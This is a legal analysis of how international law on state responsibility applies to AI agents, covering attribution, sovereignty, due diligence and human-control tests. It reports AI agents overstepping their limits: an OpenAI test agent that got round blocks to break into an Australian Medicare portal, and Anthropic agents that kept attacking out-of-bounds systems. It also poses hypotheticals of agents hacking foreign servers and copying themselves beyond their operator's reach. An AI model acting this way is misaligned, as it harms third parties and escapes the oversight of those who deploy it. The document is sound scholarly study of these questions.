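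She therefore proposes that if states ever field fully autonomous weapons, the law should treat the weapons as state "agents" and attribute their conduct to the state as if they were state organs. By "fully autonomous" she means a machine-learning weapon that can change its own rules of operation beyond a predetermined framework, unlike existing systems that choose targets within categories people have defined. She presents this explicitly as a proposal for future law, and adds that it would not make the weapon a subject of international law or a moral agent.

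Pacholska's legal basis is the International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion on reparation for injuries suffered in the service of the United Nations. The opinion defined an agent of the UN very broadly, as "any person through whom it acts". She sees nothing in this definition that excludes an object. But the word "person" seems to be an obstacle, and the court was thinking of people such as Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine who had been murdered.

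The worry about fairness is also weaker than it looks, because attributing a commander's act to the state does not establish that the commander was at fault. A criminal conviction would require proof of a mental element, which the law of state responsibility generally does not require, and the army can decide separately whether to discipline anyone. Pacholska has identified a real gap, however, since international law has no general regime that makes states responsible for their objects, only special ones such as the regime for space objects.

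Jaemin Lee doubts that owners should be responsible for systems beyond human control. According to Rohit Gupta's reply in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), Lee also suggests that an AI system might itself be an "entity" or "organ" if a state delegates authority to it. Under Article 4, a state's internal law helps determine what its organs are, so a state could in principle give a program that status.

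Gupta rejects this reading because every such term in the Articles is meant to identify the humans behind the conduct. Gupta accepts attribution through the people who deploy today's systems but sees a problem with fully autonomous ones, since Article 7 covers only the commander who approved the system. For these, Gupta would rely on the state's duty to prevent harm to other states and to protect human rights. Gupta admits that this solution has a weakness, because the duty requires only reasonable efforts. A government could reply that it did its best and that nobody could have foreseen what the system did.

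Gupta's reply also exaggerates Boutin's position. Gupta describes her as absolving the state when a fully autonomous system exceeds its mandate, but she suggests applying Article 8 so that the state would remain responsible.

Haataja is more open to treating software as an actor. Suppose a government gives its software agents legal personality, as legal systems have done for ships, temples and idols, and then claims that the agents' acts are not the state's. Haataja thinks the existing rules could deal with this. The term "entity" in Articles 4 and 5 is broad and does not depend on legal status. Even if the software had no official position, a court could treat it as a de facto state organ, because it would be completely dependent on the state that programmed and registered it.

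That last step is doubtful, because in the contras' case the International Court of Justice also required the state to have used its power over the group. An agent that a government creates and then leaves alone for months would depend on that government, but the government might not have exercised the necessary control. Haataja answers that software can operate only according to its programming and in pursuit of the goal people gave it. This describes Stuxnet well, but it fits an agent built on a trained model less well, because the developers did not write out its behaviour line by line and may not be able to say what goal it is pursuing.

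Article 8 raises a narrower textual question, because it covers only "a person or group of persons" and does not mention entities. Some evidence supports reading "person" broadly. Haataja notes that the drafters replaced "individual" with "person" to include legal persons such as companies, and that the commentary to Article 8 also refers to entities. If a country gave software legal personality, it would arguably be a legal person too.

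The evidence against applying Article 8 to a program is stronger. According to the Commission's commentary, a state acts only if some person or group of people has acted or failed to act. Companies meet this requirement because they are made up of people. A New York judge relied on the same point in 2015 when refusing to treat two chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo, as legal persons. The judge distinguished them from corporations, which "are still composed of humans". People write and run software, but it is not composed of them. As the Articles stand, a program is neither a person nor a group of persons, so a court would have to extend Article 8 to cover it.

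Treating the agent as a tool therefore fits the present law best of the three possibilities and needs no new doctrine. Treating it as an organ would usually produce the same result but would stretch the text. Treating it as a proxy would also stretch the text, and would make it easier for the state to escape responsibility.

### A defensive agent that attacks another state's server

A wrongful act requires both attribution and a breach of an international obligation, and AI makes more difference to the breach. Writing for EJIL: Talk! in 2026, Tsvetelina van Benthem asks in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* what would follow if an AI model that a state used for its own defence interfered with another state's sovereignty without the deployers' knowledge. The question is less hypothetical than it was when Boutin and Pacholska wrote. Van Benthem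 cites several incidents at AI companies in 2026, including one in which an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation.

With some details added, her hypothetical might run as follows. An army cyber unit in State A uses an agent to protect government networks. The unit tells it to stop intrusions and keep services running, and forbids it to act outside A's systems. One night, criminals attack A through a server they have hijacked at State B's customs service. The agent breaks into the server and disables it, so B cannot clear goods at its ports for two days. The officers on duty in A learn about it the next morning.

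The operation is attributable to A because the unit is an organ of A and was running the agent as part of its official work. B does not have to show that an officer ordered the intrusion, knew about it or could have stopped it. The operation is attributable to A even though the agent broke its rules. Under Article 7, it would still be attributable if an officer had also broken the rules, for example by switching off the restriction on outside systems.

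Boutin's approach would probably lead to the same result, since officials deployed the agent and set its limits, much as they do with an air defence system. If a court treated the agent as a proxy, A would have a better defence, because it could argue that it had forbidden the intrusion and that its officers did not direct or control the operation. B's harder task would be to prove that the intruder was A's agent. According to Schmitt, autonomy can complicate attribution as a matter of fact without making it more difficult as a matter of law.

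B would most likely rely on the obligation to respect its sovereignty. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, sets out two kinds of violation. These are infringing a state's territorial integrity and interfering with its inherently governmental functions. Collecting customs duties is one such function.

A might deny that this duty exists as a separate rule. In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that cyber operations below the level of unlawful intervention break no specific rule of sovereignty. France, the Netherlands, Austria, Switzerland and the Czech Republic take the opposite view, which Schmitt considers more defensible. On the British view, B would have to show an unlawful intervention, which requires coercion. Disabling a server to stop an attack is not an attempt to force B to do anything,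 so B could lose its case for a reason unrelated to AI.

If the duty exists, A will object that nobody meant to touch B's server. Under the Commission's commentary, only the act matters, whatever the state intended, unless the particular obligation requires a mental element. Haataja finds no requirement of intention in the rule on sovereignty, so on that view A's ignorance does not help it.

In Van Benthem's view, whether a breach requires intent depends on the obligation. "Interference" with a government function can suggest a purpose. But a military patrol that crosses a border because of a faulty map has still entered foreign territory without permission, and it would be odd if a cyber intrusion were lawful merely because no human had chosen the target. Requiring intent would also favour states that use opaque systems. Marques argues that AI makes mental states difficult and sometimes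 impossible to establish, and that this reinforces a trend in the law on the use of force from intention towards effects. The same reasoning supports a rule on sovereignty that does not require intent.

The answer would differ for other obligations. Genocide requires a specific intent, so a malfunction could not amount to genocide by itself. If A's agent had caused serious physical damage, B might allege an unlawful use of force. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that the law on resorting to force requires a state to act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. On that view, the dispute would depend on how A had tested and supervised the agent before the accident.

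A could say that its agent mistook B's customs service for an attacker. The Articles do not list mistake as a general excuse, so it helps A only if the obligation itself allows for it. A also cannot easily call the intrusion a countermeasure, because criminals had hijacked B's server without B's involvement. Unless B had breached its own duty of due diligence, B had committed no wrong for A to respond to.

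Scholars disagree about whether the laws of war allow for mistakes. In one of Pacholska's examples, villagers carrying machetes for protection flee towards a military base at night. The base's defence system flags them as a threat, and they do not react to warnings. In the first version, human sentries confirm that the group looks hostile and the commander orders fire. Pacholska considers it defensible that this honest and reasonable mistake does not breach the rule against attacking civilians. She cites a 2005 award of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which accepted that Eritrean shelling might have damaged civilian property but looked for proof of deliberate or indiscriminate attacks.

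In the second version, a fully autonomous system fires without human approval. Pacholska finds a breach because the base did not do everything feasible to verify the target. The villagers die in both versions, and the human check produces the same error as the machine. The versions differ in the precautions the state took, so on her view human involvement matters to breach but not to attribution. Gaeta disagrees about the first version because she thinks honest and reasonable mistakes do not prevent a violation of many of these rules, including the ban on attacking civilians.

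A's last argument would be force majeure. Article 23 excuses a state if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. This does not apply if the situation is due to the state's own conduct or if the state assumed the risk.

Pacholska observes that lawyers usually regard a simple mechanical malfunction of a weapon as force majeure, whereas an overlooked design failure could make the state responsible for an inadequate weapons review. An agent that picks a forbidden way to reach its goal looks more like a design failure, because nothing broke. State A gave the agent a broad goal, the ability to break into computers and a route to the internet, and it could have withheld any of them. It is also hard to call such behaviour unforeseen after the incidents of 2026. Gaeta thinks Article 23's conditions for force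 majeure would not be easy to meet.

A would have a better case if a fault in a properly maintained computer had corrupted the restriction on outside systems. Under the Commission's commentary, a state can still have a case if it contributed to the situation unwittingly and in good faith, as long as its contribution did not make the event any less unforeseen. Even then, A would have to show that compliance had become impossible, not just more difficult. A could hardly show that if its officers had a working off switch and nobody was watching the agent.

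Unless A has an excuse, it must stop the agent if it is still active and compensate B for the losses the shutdown caused. Boutin emphasises that a responsible state may also have to give assurances that the wrong will not happen again. For A, that would probably mean changing the agent's permissions or taking it out of service.

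## What if a private company or a hacker runs the agent?

When a private company or a hacker runs an AI agent, the agent's actions are usually not acts of any state. To hold a state responsible for them, a claimant must show a legal link between that state and whoever runs the agent.

A real case shows how hard that can be. In June 2026, an AI agent that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website. Much of the record is now public, and almost nothing in it points to the US government.

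### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agency called Services Australia publishes statistics about it, including spending, on a website. On 18 June, OpenAI's research team gave an internal model a task about public spending on medicines. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent was repeatedly blocked, tried other ways to get the information and ended up with unauthorised access. It reached public and non-public files and wrote files to the server.

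Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. It dates the breach to around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

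The damage seems to have been small. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the portal's contents non-sensitive. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, say the portal contained private information, but they agree that the agents did not reach anyone's medical records.

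Australia objected at least as much to the delay. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing old training and test runs (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). It was doing the review because its agents had compromised another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. OpenAI waited 30 days, then emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the intrusion nine days after the email arrived.

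Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 24 September, Australian time. He had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken far too long and had given notice in an unacceptable way. He announced a taskforce and said the government would seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* (Hall, 2026) reports that he promised legal consequences, though nobody had yet brought a court case over this kind of autonomous hacking.

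OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), posted on 28 September. It admitted that its models had accessed several Australian government websites without authorisation, including those of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department, and that it should have handled its response better. It said it had held back because it wanted to give a full account, and that it had since cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company conceded it had botched the matter.

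### Was it an act of the United States?

A reporter in New York asked Albanese whether a state was behind the intrusion. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, published the next day, said there was no suggestion that Washington had ordered it, and that OpenAI did not appear to have either. An American intelligence operation seems unlikely, since OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website over the summer, according to Smalley and Greig.

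OpenAI is not an organ of the United States under Article 4. It is also far from completely dependent on the United States, because it is a private company that chooses its own research and products. Australia would therefore have to rely on Article 5, 8 or 11.

Article 5 would apply only if an American law gave OpenAI governmental authority, like the immigration powers delegated to airlines in an example from the International Law Commission's commentary. No known law did so, and looking up what Australia spends on medicines is not a governmental task. Selling AI services to the US government does not give OpenAI governmental authority either.

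Chatham House (2026), a London research institute that has studied Russia's use of hackers, says Article 5 is hard to satisfy, partly because official and private conduct are hard to tell apart. It suggests that telling them apart may be easier if the conduct is systematic and recurrent, so that the state ought to have known about it. Australia could try this argument because OpenAI's agents entered several government sites. But repetition can only help show that a body was using public powers it already had, and OpenAI had no such powers.

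Article 5 could matter a great deal for other companies. Chen and colleagues describe cyber operations by actors outside the state's formal structure as the most common case, and a government might well give some of those actors legal powers. Suppose a statute authorises a telecoms company to find and disable malicious servers, and the AI agent it uses for the job disables a hospital's server in another country by mistake. Because the company was exercising a public power, the shutdown would be the state's act, even if the agent went beyond what the statute allowed (Article 7). The hospital's government would not have to prove that any official controlled the company.

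Article 8 requires instructions, direction or control, and Australia has no evidence of any of them. Chatham House lists kinds of involvement that do not meet this test, including suggesting targets, providing money, deliberately ignoring a group's conduct and gently encouraging it from a distance. The White House has promoted American AI to its allies as "trusted technology", but promoting an industry is less involvement than anything on that list. How well OpenAI controlled its own agent does not matter here, because Article 8 concerns the link between the US government and the people at OpenAI.

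Article 11 would apply only if the US government had adopted the intrusion as its own. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's 1980 judgment on the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. Militants overran the embassy on 4 November 1979 and took its staff hostage. The court found no proof that they were acting for Iran at the time. About two weeks later, Ayatollah Khomeini decreed that the embassy and the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the former Shah for trial and returned his property. The court held that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state because Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved it and decided to prolong it.

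The United States has done nothing comparable. The intrusion was over before any official is known to have heard of it, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access. Praise after the event would not be enough either. In 2017, President Vladimir Putin said that "patriotic hackers" might have interfered in American elections. Chatham House thinks his remarks would probably not meet Article 11 on their own, but might have done so if he had unequivocally endorsed the hackers' acts as part of a Russian state effort. In the Australian case, the closest equivalent would be for an American agency to learn of the access and tell OpenAI to keep it open.

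OpenAI's apology has no effect under Article 11, because a company cannot adopt conduct on behalf of a government. The apology may matter in an Australian court, where OpenAI itself could be a defendant. Van Benthem writes in EJIL: Talk! that the incident concerns relations between industry and governments, and that similar incidents may soon involve relations between states.

### Does government screening amount to control?

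Australia might argue that the US government now has so much power over AI companies that it controls what they do. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the American AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

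Even if that description is right, it would not make the Medicare breach an act of the United States. The framework covers the release of models, and the agent that entered the portal was an internal model in a company test. A government can decide whether a product reaches the market without deciding how the company's researchers use it.

The contras' case supports the same conclusion, because the International Court of Justice did not treat the power to cut off aid as control in itself. The Commerce Department used its power over Anthropic only to stop a release. Controlling OpenAI's test would have required something different, such as choosing the websites, supervising the run or deciding when it should end.

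A closer case would arise if officials refused to approve a model until the company had tested its hacking ability, and the agent escaped during the test and entered a foreign network. A claimant could call the testing requirement an instruction and the intrusion incidental to the mission. The argument would probably fail, because a company that tests its own product to get permission to sell it is acting for itself. The commentary's typical case under Article 8 is a private person whom the state recruits to carry out a task as its auxiliary. However, the more closely officials specify the test, the more the company looks like a contractor carrying out the government's own evaluation.

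No court has ruled on any of these situations, but the Articles suggest the following answers:

| Change to the Medicare facts | Provision | Act of the state? |
|---|---|---|
| The government can block the model's release but has no part in the test | Article 8 | No |
| The government makes a general safety test a condition of release | Article 8 | Probably not |
| An agency pays the company to get into the portal | Article 8 | Yes |
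| A government laboratory runs the test itself | Articles 4 and 7 | Yes |
| The agency learns of the access and has the company keep it open | Articles 8 and 11 | Yes from then on; the original break-in only if the agency adopts that too |

This result has a practical advantage, because governments would have a reason to supervise less if supervision alone made them responsible for everything a company's agents did. Under the effective control test, officials can inspect a dangerous model without making the company's mistakes acts of the state. What they learn may still count against the state, because knowledge is important to its own duty to prevent harm.

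### When the hackers work for a state

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes hackers who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign.

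The chain here runs from a state to the hackers, and from the hackers to the agent. The second link is easier to establish in law, although the agent's large share of the work attracted most of the attention. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the move from scouting a network to breaking into it. The agent was their tool, so they remain responsible for the break-in even though it did much of the work.

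The link between the state and the hackers is the difficult one. "State-sponsored", a term from security research, covers relationships that the law treats very differently. If the hackers belonged to a military or intelligence unit, Article 4 would apply and no control test would be necessary. Chatham House gives Unit 61398 of the Chinese army as an example. If they were contractors and an official had ordered the campaign, China would be responsible under Article 8. If they were independent criminals whom the authorities occasionally paid and otherwise left alone, the relationship would probably not meet the International Court of Justice's test.

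Anthropic's public account describes what the hackers did with its product in much more detail than how they were connected to any Chinese ministry. A company that hosts an agent can see the commands its customers type but not their conversations with their superiors. Its logs are therefore excellent evidence of whether the hackers controlled the agent, but they may contain nothing about whether a state controlled the hackers.

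The distinction between an organ and a contractor would also matter if the agent did something nobody wanted. For example, a ministry might order a contractor to copy research from a foreign chemical company, and the contractor's agent might damage a safety system while searching for the files. The damage would be the state's act if an army unit had caused it, but when a contractor causes it, it is the state's act only if it was incidental to the mission. The ministry would have a weaker defence if it knew that the contractor would leave most of the work to an agent, because using an agent carries the risk of such errors. This argument extends the commentary to facts its drafters never considered, and a court might prefer to treat the damage as a separate act.

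Rented AI agents also weaken one kind of evidence that claimants used to rely on, which is a group's dependence on a state for supplies and training. Chatham House notes that the attribution rules date from a time when proxies fought with guns and tanks that mostly only states could provide, whereas hackers can now buy capable tools cheaply without state help. The contras needed the CIA for rifles, training and intelligence, but the hackers in the 2025 campaign got their most productive tool, an AI agent, from a company in San Francisco. A claimant would find it harder to show that such a group was completely dependent on a government, and there may be no deliveries or training camps to investigate.

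Some lawyers therefore want a looser test, such as overall control or an even weaker "soft control". They describe a real problem, but a looser test would solve little of it. Even overall control requires the state to finance or equip the group and to help with its planning. A government that sends one message to a skilled hacker with a rented agent may do little of either. If anyone can prove the message was sent, it counts as an instruction under the existing rule. Chatham House expects that any change would take years to agree, and sees more promise in holding states responsible for sheltering and inciting hackers on their territory.

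### What a state owes for private agents

A state that is not responsible for a private agent's act may still have broken its own duty of due diligence. The usual starting point is the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The court still held Albania responsible, because no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

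The judges allowed Britain to use circumstantial evidence to prove that Albania knew about the mines, because a state's exclusive control of its territory makes direct proof hard for outsiders to get. They did not presume that Albania knew merely because the mines were in its waters. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and experts concluded that its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines there. The judges held Albania responsible for failing to warn the approaching ships.

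That last point applies well to AI agents, because a government that learns a company's agent has broken into a foreign hospital or ministry can easily warn that country. OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia what it had found. If American officials had known during those weeks and kept quiet, Australia would have had a complaint against the United States as well as the company. There is no public evidence that they knew.

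The Tehran judgment applied a similar idea to the first phase of the embassy seizure. It held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, since the authorities knew their duty, had the means to perform it and did nothing, but not for the militants' attack itself. Treaties give embassies special protection, so the case does not establish an equally strict duty to protect every foreign computer.

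In the Bosnian Genocide case, the court held that the Genocide Convention requires states to use all means reasonably available to them to prevent genocide, even outside their own territory. How much a state must do depends on its "capacity to influence" the people likely to commit the crime, which depends on factors such as distance, political links and the state's legal powers. The duty begins when the state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders than any other state and could not show that it had used any of it to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica.

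The United States can clearly influence OpenAI through export controls, criminal law and its power as a customer, and the Anthropic episode showed that it can have a model withdrawn. The state screening that did little to establish control under Article 8 would be strong evidence here, because it gives officials advance knowledge of what a model can do and the means to demand better safeguards. But the court warned that it was interpreting the Genocide Convention, not laying down a general rule for every duty to prevent harm. A claimant could use its reasoning about influence only after establishing some other duty that applied to AI agents.

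Bosnia received no compensation for this breach because it had not shown with enough certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had met its obligations. The court only declared that Serbia had violated the Convention. A state harmed by another country's lax supervision of AI companies could face the same problem, since it may be impossible to tell whether better rules would have stopped a particular agent.

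The July 2025 climate opinion gives the fullest recent account of what due diligence involves. The International Court of Justice called the standard stringent and expected states to adopt rules that cover private as well as public operators, and to monitor and enforce them. The measures required depend on a state's capabilities and the available scientific knowledge. By analogy, a country with major AI companies might have to require them to contain their agents during tests and report intrusions quickly. The analogy is limited because the court was applying a well-established rule against significant harm to the environment and did not discuss computers.

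### Does the duty apply in cyberspace?

States disagree about whether they have a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace. In 2015, a United Nations group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. Chatham House reports that most states that have published a position regard due diligence as binding, as do the European Union and the African Union. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept that it is customary law.

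Supporters of a binding duty can point out that the court in Corfu Channel stated a general principle, without limiting it to the sea or mines. It would be strange if Albania had to warn ships about a minefield but could ignore a server that was disabling foreign hospitals. Sceptics reply that custom depends on what states do and accept as law, and that governments deliberately called the 2015 norm voluntary. The argument from principle seems much stronger for a narrow duty to act against known and serious harm than for a broad duty to monitor networks or prevent harm in advance, where even supporters disagree about what the law requires.

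Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* suggests that states arguably have a broad duty to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory, and that this duty covers malfunctions as well as misuse. It also says that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. This is right for most companies but too sweeping as a general rule, since an army's use of an agent would be attributable under Article 4.

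A claim by Australia over the Medicare breach would be weak even if the due diligence duty is binding. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 limits the duty to cyber operations with serious adverse consequences for another state, and reading spending statistics and file names probably does not qualify. Proving that the respondent state knew of the intrusion would also be difficult, because OpenAI itself did not notice it for 54 days. The likely respondent is also the most prominent government to deny that the duty exists.

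A repeat of the incident would put the United States in a worse position. By early October 2026, EJIL: Talk! had listed intrusions by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and on a German website, along with several involving Anthropic's model Claude. The Lowy Institute reports that Anthropic's agents kept attacking outside systems for hours after the company's own logs showed that the target was out of bounds. No government that follows the industry can now call this kind of behaviour unforeseeable. The law is unsettled on whether such general awareness is enough or a state must know about the particular operation.

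The 2025 espionage campaign would raise due diligence questions for China and the United States. Even if the hackers were not acting for China, it might have to act against them once it knew what they were doing from its territory. The United States could also face scrutiny because the hackers were using an American company's service. That company, Anthropic, closed their accounts, informed the affected organisations and contacted the authorities, roughly as a careful government would want.

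States have firmer duties in wartime. The Geneva Conventions require them to ensure respect for the law of war. Chatham House concludes that Russia and Ukraine must therefore make the rules known to civilian hackers and suppress violations, even where the hackers' acts are not attributable to either state. In 2023, advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross drew up eight rules for such hackers. One forbids tools that spread automatically and damage military and civilian objects indiscriminately. A volunteer who tells an AI agent to attack whatever it can reach in an enemy country could easily break that rule, and a government that had urged volunteers to do so would be responsible for its own encouragement.

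### What the injured state can do

An injured state has fewer lawful responses when it cannot attribute an attack to a state. It can protest, expel diplomats or prosecute the people involved under its own law. Countermeasures are harder to justify. According to Chatham House, France and Switzerland consider a breach of due diligence sufficient grounds for them, but this depends on accepting that due diligence is a binding duty. Scholars disagree about whether the injured state may then act directly against the hackers or must direct its response at the state that hosts them.

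An agent that is still causing damage creates a more urgent problem, because attribution takes time. The injured state might want to disable the foreign server the agent is using before knowing who is responsible. International law allows a state to plead necessity without attributing the damage to anyone, and several European states and Japan accept that the plea applies to cyber operations. The conditions are strict. An essential interest must be in grave and imminent danger, and the response must be the only way to protect it and must not seriously impair another state's essential interests. The Medicare breach did not come close to meeting these conditions. An agent that was shutting down a country's power grid might meet them, but disabling the server would not be the only way to protect the grid if the company running the agent could stop it when asked.

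## Could the tests define when humans keep control of an agent?

The control tests could supply part of a definition of human control over an agent. Command responsibility comes closest, because it defines a commander's control as the material ability to prevent or correct subordinates' actions, and people dealing with a misbehaving agent mostly need to know whether anyone still has that ability. The International Court of Justice's effective control test is narrower. It concerns whether people are directing a particular operation, and an agent that nobody is directing may still be easy to switch off.

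Using the tests this way means treating the deployer as the state and the agent as the proxy. No court has done this, and Article 8 does not provide for it because it covers only persons. But a test can still be useful for describing an agent even if it does not legally apply to one.

### From legal tests to observable facts

Complete dependence requires that the group cannot operate without the state and that the state actually runs all its activities. To test the first condition for an agent, investigators could find out who pays for the computers it runs on, who holds the model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces) and who issued its passwords. They could also look for money or accounts that the deployer does not control. The best evidence would come from withdrawing these supplies and seeing whether the agent stops. The end of American aid provided a similar rough test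 for the contras. Proving the second condition would require a record of the deployer's decisions across everything the agent does. Few deployers could produce one, because they delegate so that the agent can decide how to do the work.

Effective control depends on who started a particular operation, who chose or approved the target, and who decided how the operation should proceed and end. Timestamped approval records would be good evidence. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the user's goal autonomy, the freedom to set the goal, from the agent's solution autonomy, the freedom to choose how to reach it. A deployer who only sets a goal has started the operation but has left most of its course to the agent.

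Overall control depends on who equips the group and helps plan its general activity. For an AI agent, the equivalent facts are who chose the model, connected its tools, set its permissions and wrote its standing instructions. Nearly every deployer does these things, so the test would distinguish a deployer from a bystander but would not show how closely the deployer controls the agent.

Command responsibility requires different evidence. Nobody can punish software, but people can block its actions, halt it or repair the damage. The relevant evidence is whether warnings reach a person, whether that person has the authority and technical means to stop the agent, and whether the stop takes effect before the harm becomes irreversible.

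Criminal law treats a commander's knowledge and control as separate elements. For an agent the two are hard to separate, because a person with an off switch also needs to know when to press it. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, discuss the Blaškić case, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges required information that actually put the superior on notice of offences. Knowing about "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough. The Rome Statute also covers military commanders who should have known. Malik and colleagues add that a system working at machine speed may give no warning before it does harm.

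Knowledge about an agent and the power to stop it may also belong to different companies. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which the developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the user knows how it will be used but may not know its weaknesses. A definition of control would have to specify whose control it measures.

### One agent in four settings

A shipping company tells an agent to get a delayed container released from a foreign port by Friday. The agent can send emails, fill in forms and use the company's account on the port's booking system. It finds a security flaw in that system and uses it to move the container to the front of the queue. A shipment of medicines loses its place and arrives two days late.

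The company might have set the agent up in any of these ways:

- **Step-by-step approval.** An employee approves every action before the agent takes it, including the change to the queue.
- **Goal and stop button.** An employee sets the goal, watches a live record of the agent's actions and can halt it, but approves nothing in advance.
- **Goal, no live monitoring.** An employee sets the goal and goes home. The company could halt the agent, but nobody will read the record until Monday.
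- **Copied beyond reach.** The agent has copied itself to servers that the company does not control, and the copy changes the queue. The company's stop button works only on the original.

The verdicts below are this report's own and are not law. They come from applying each test by analogy, with the company as the state or commander and the agent as the armed group or subordinate.

| Setting | Complete dependence | Effective control | Overall control | Command responsibility (ability to prevent or correct) |
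|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step approval | Yes. The agent cannot run without the company, which decides every step. | Yes. An employee approved the change to the queue. | Yes. The company equips the agent and plans its work. | Yes. The employee could have refused. |
| Goal and stop button | Probably not. The agent needs the company, but the company leaves most choices to it. | Doubtful. The company started the operation and could end it, but did not steer it. | Yes. The company still equips the agent and sets its goals. | Yes, if the employee can recognise the intrusion and halt the agent in time. |
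| Goal, no live monitoring | No. The agent needs the company, but nobody is running it. | No. Nobody directed the operation once it had begun. | Yes. The equipment and the goal still come from the company. | Not in time. The power exists, but nobody knows there is a reason to use it. |
| Copied beyond reach | No. The copy runs without the company. | No. Nobody at the company can direct the copy. | Probably not. The company equipped the original but neither supplies the copy nor plans its work. | No, for the company. The firm that hosts the copy might be able to stop it. |

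Human control weakens from one row to the next, and the tests stop being met at different points. Effective control becomes doubtful once humans have only a stop button instead of approving the agent's actions. The ability to prevent harm is lost when nobody is watching the agent. Overall control lasts until the agent leaves the company's systems. A definition could use these points to separate three situations that people often treat as one: nobody is steering the agent, nobody can intervene in time, and the agent is out of reach.

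The "doubtful" verdict is the most debatable. Under Talmon's formula, which concerns control over an operation from start to finish, an employee who watches live and can halt the agent might have control. The unused power to cut off the contras' aid did not count as control, but watching each action and letting it go ahead is much closer to running an operation than holding that power was. If the employee had time to object, a court might reasonably treat silence as approval.

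The "yes" for step-by-step approval also needs a caveat, because an employee asked for 400 approvals in an afternoon will probably stop reading them. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will rubber-stamp an AI system's suggestions. The company's records would then appear to show effective control even though nobody had made a decision.

A military commander who goes home for the weekend may still be to blame for what happens, since failing to stay informed can itself be the fault. But blame is separate from control. The shipping company may well be at fault for leaving the agent alone, precisely because it gave up the chance to intervene.

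### Meaningful human control

The best-known standard made for autonomous systems is meaningful human control. According to Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (2024), the British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase to prominence from 2013. (The organisation shares its name with the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons.) Supporters of the standard argued that machines should not apply force without any human control, and that some human control is too weak to count, such as when a person presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation.

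Many governments took to the phrase quickly. Unlike a ban, it left room for some autonomous functions, and it let diplomats discuss control without first agreeing on what "autonomy" means. Abbink and colleagues accept that the phrase's precise meaning is still unsettled.

The standard philosophical account of human control, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, has two conditions, tracking and tracing. As *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) summarises them, the system must track the relevant human reasons, and its outcomes must be traceable to a human who understood what it could do.

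In the shipping example, tracking means the agent responds to everything the company has reason to care about, including staying out of other people's computers. An agent that breaks into the booking system fails this condition unless someone at the company wanted the break-in. If the agent instead found the flaw and reported it to the port, it would meet the condition even if nobody was watching.

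The legal tests have no equivalent of the tracking condition. A militia that spares its prisoners out of principle is not under a foreign government's control merely because that government would have wanted the same. Even overall control requires the state to have a role in organising or planning, however closely its aims match the group's. Engineers want agents that, without supervision, do what their deployers would wish. An agent could therefore satisfy the tracking condition even when nobody has effective control of what it does.

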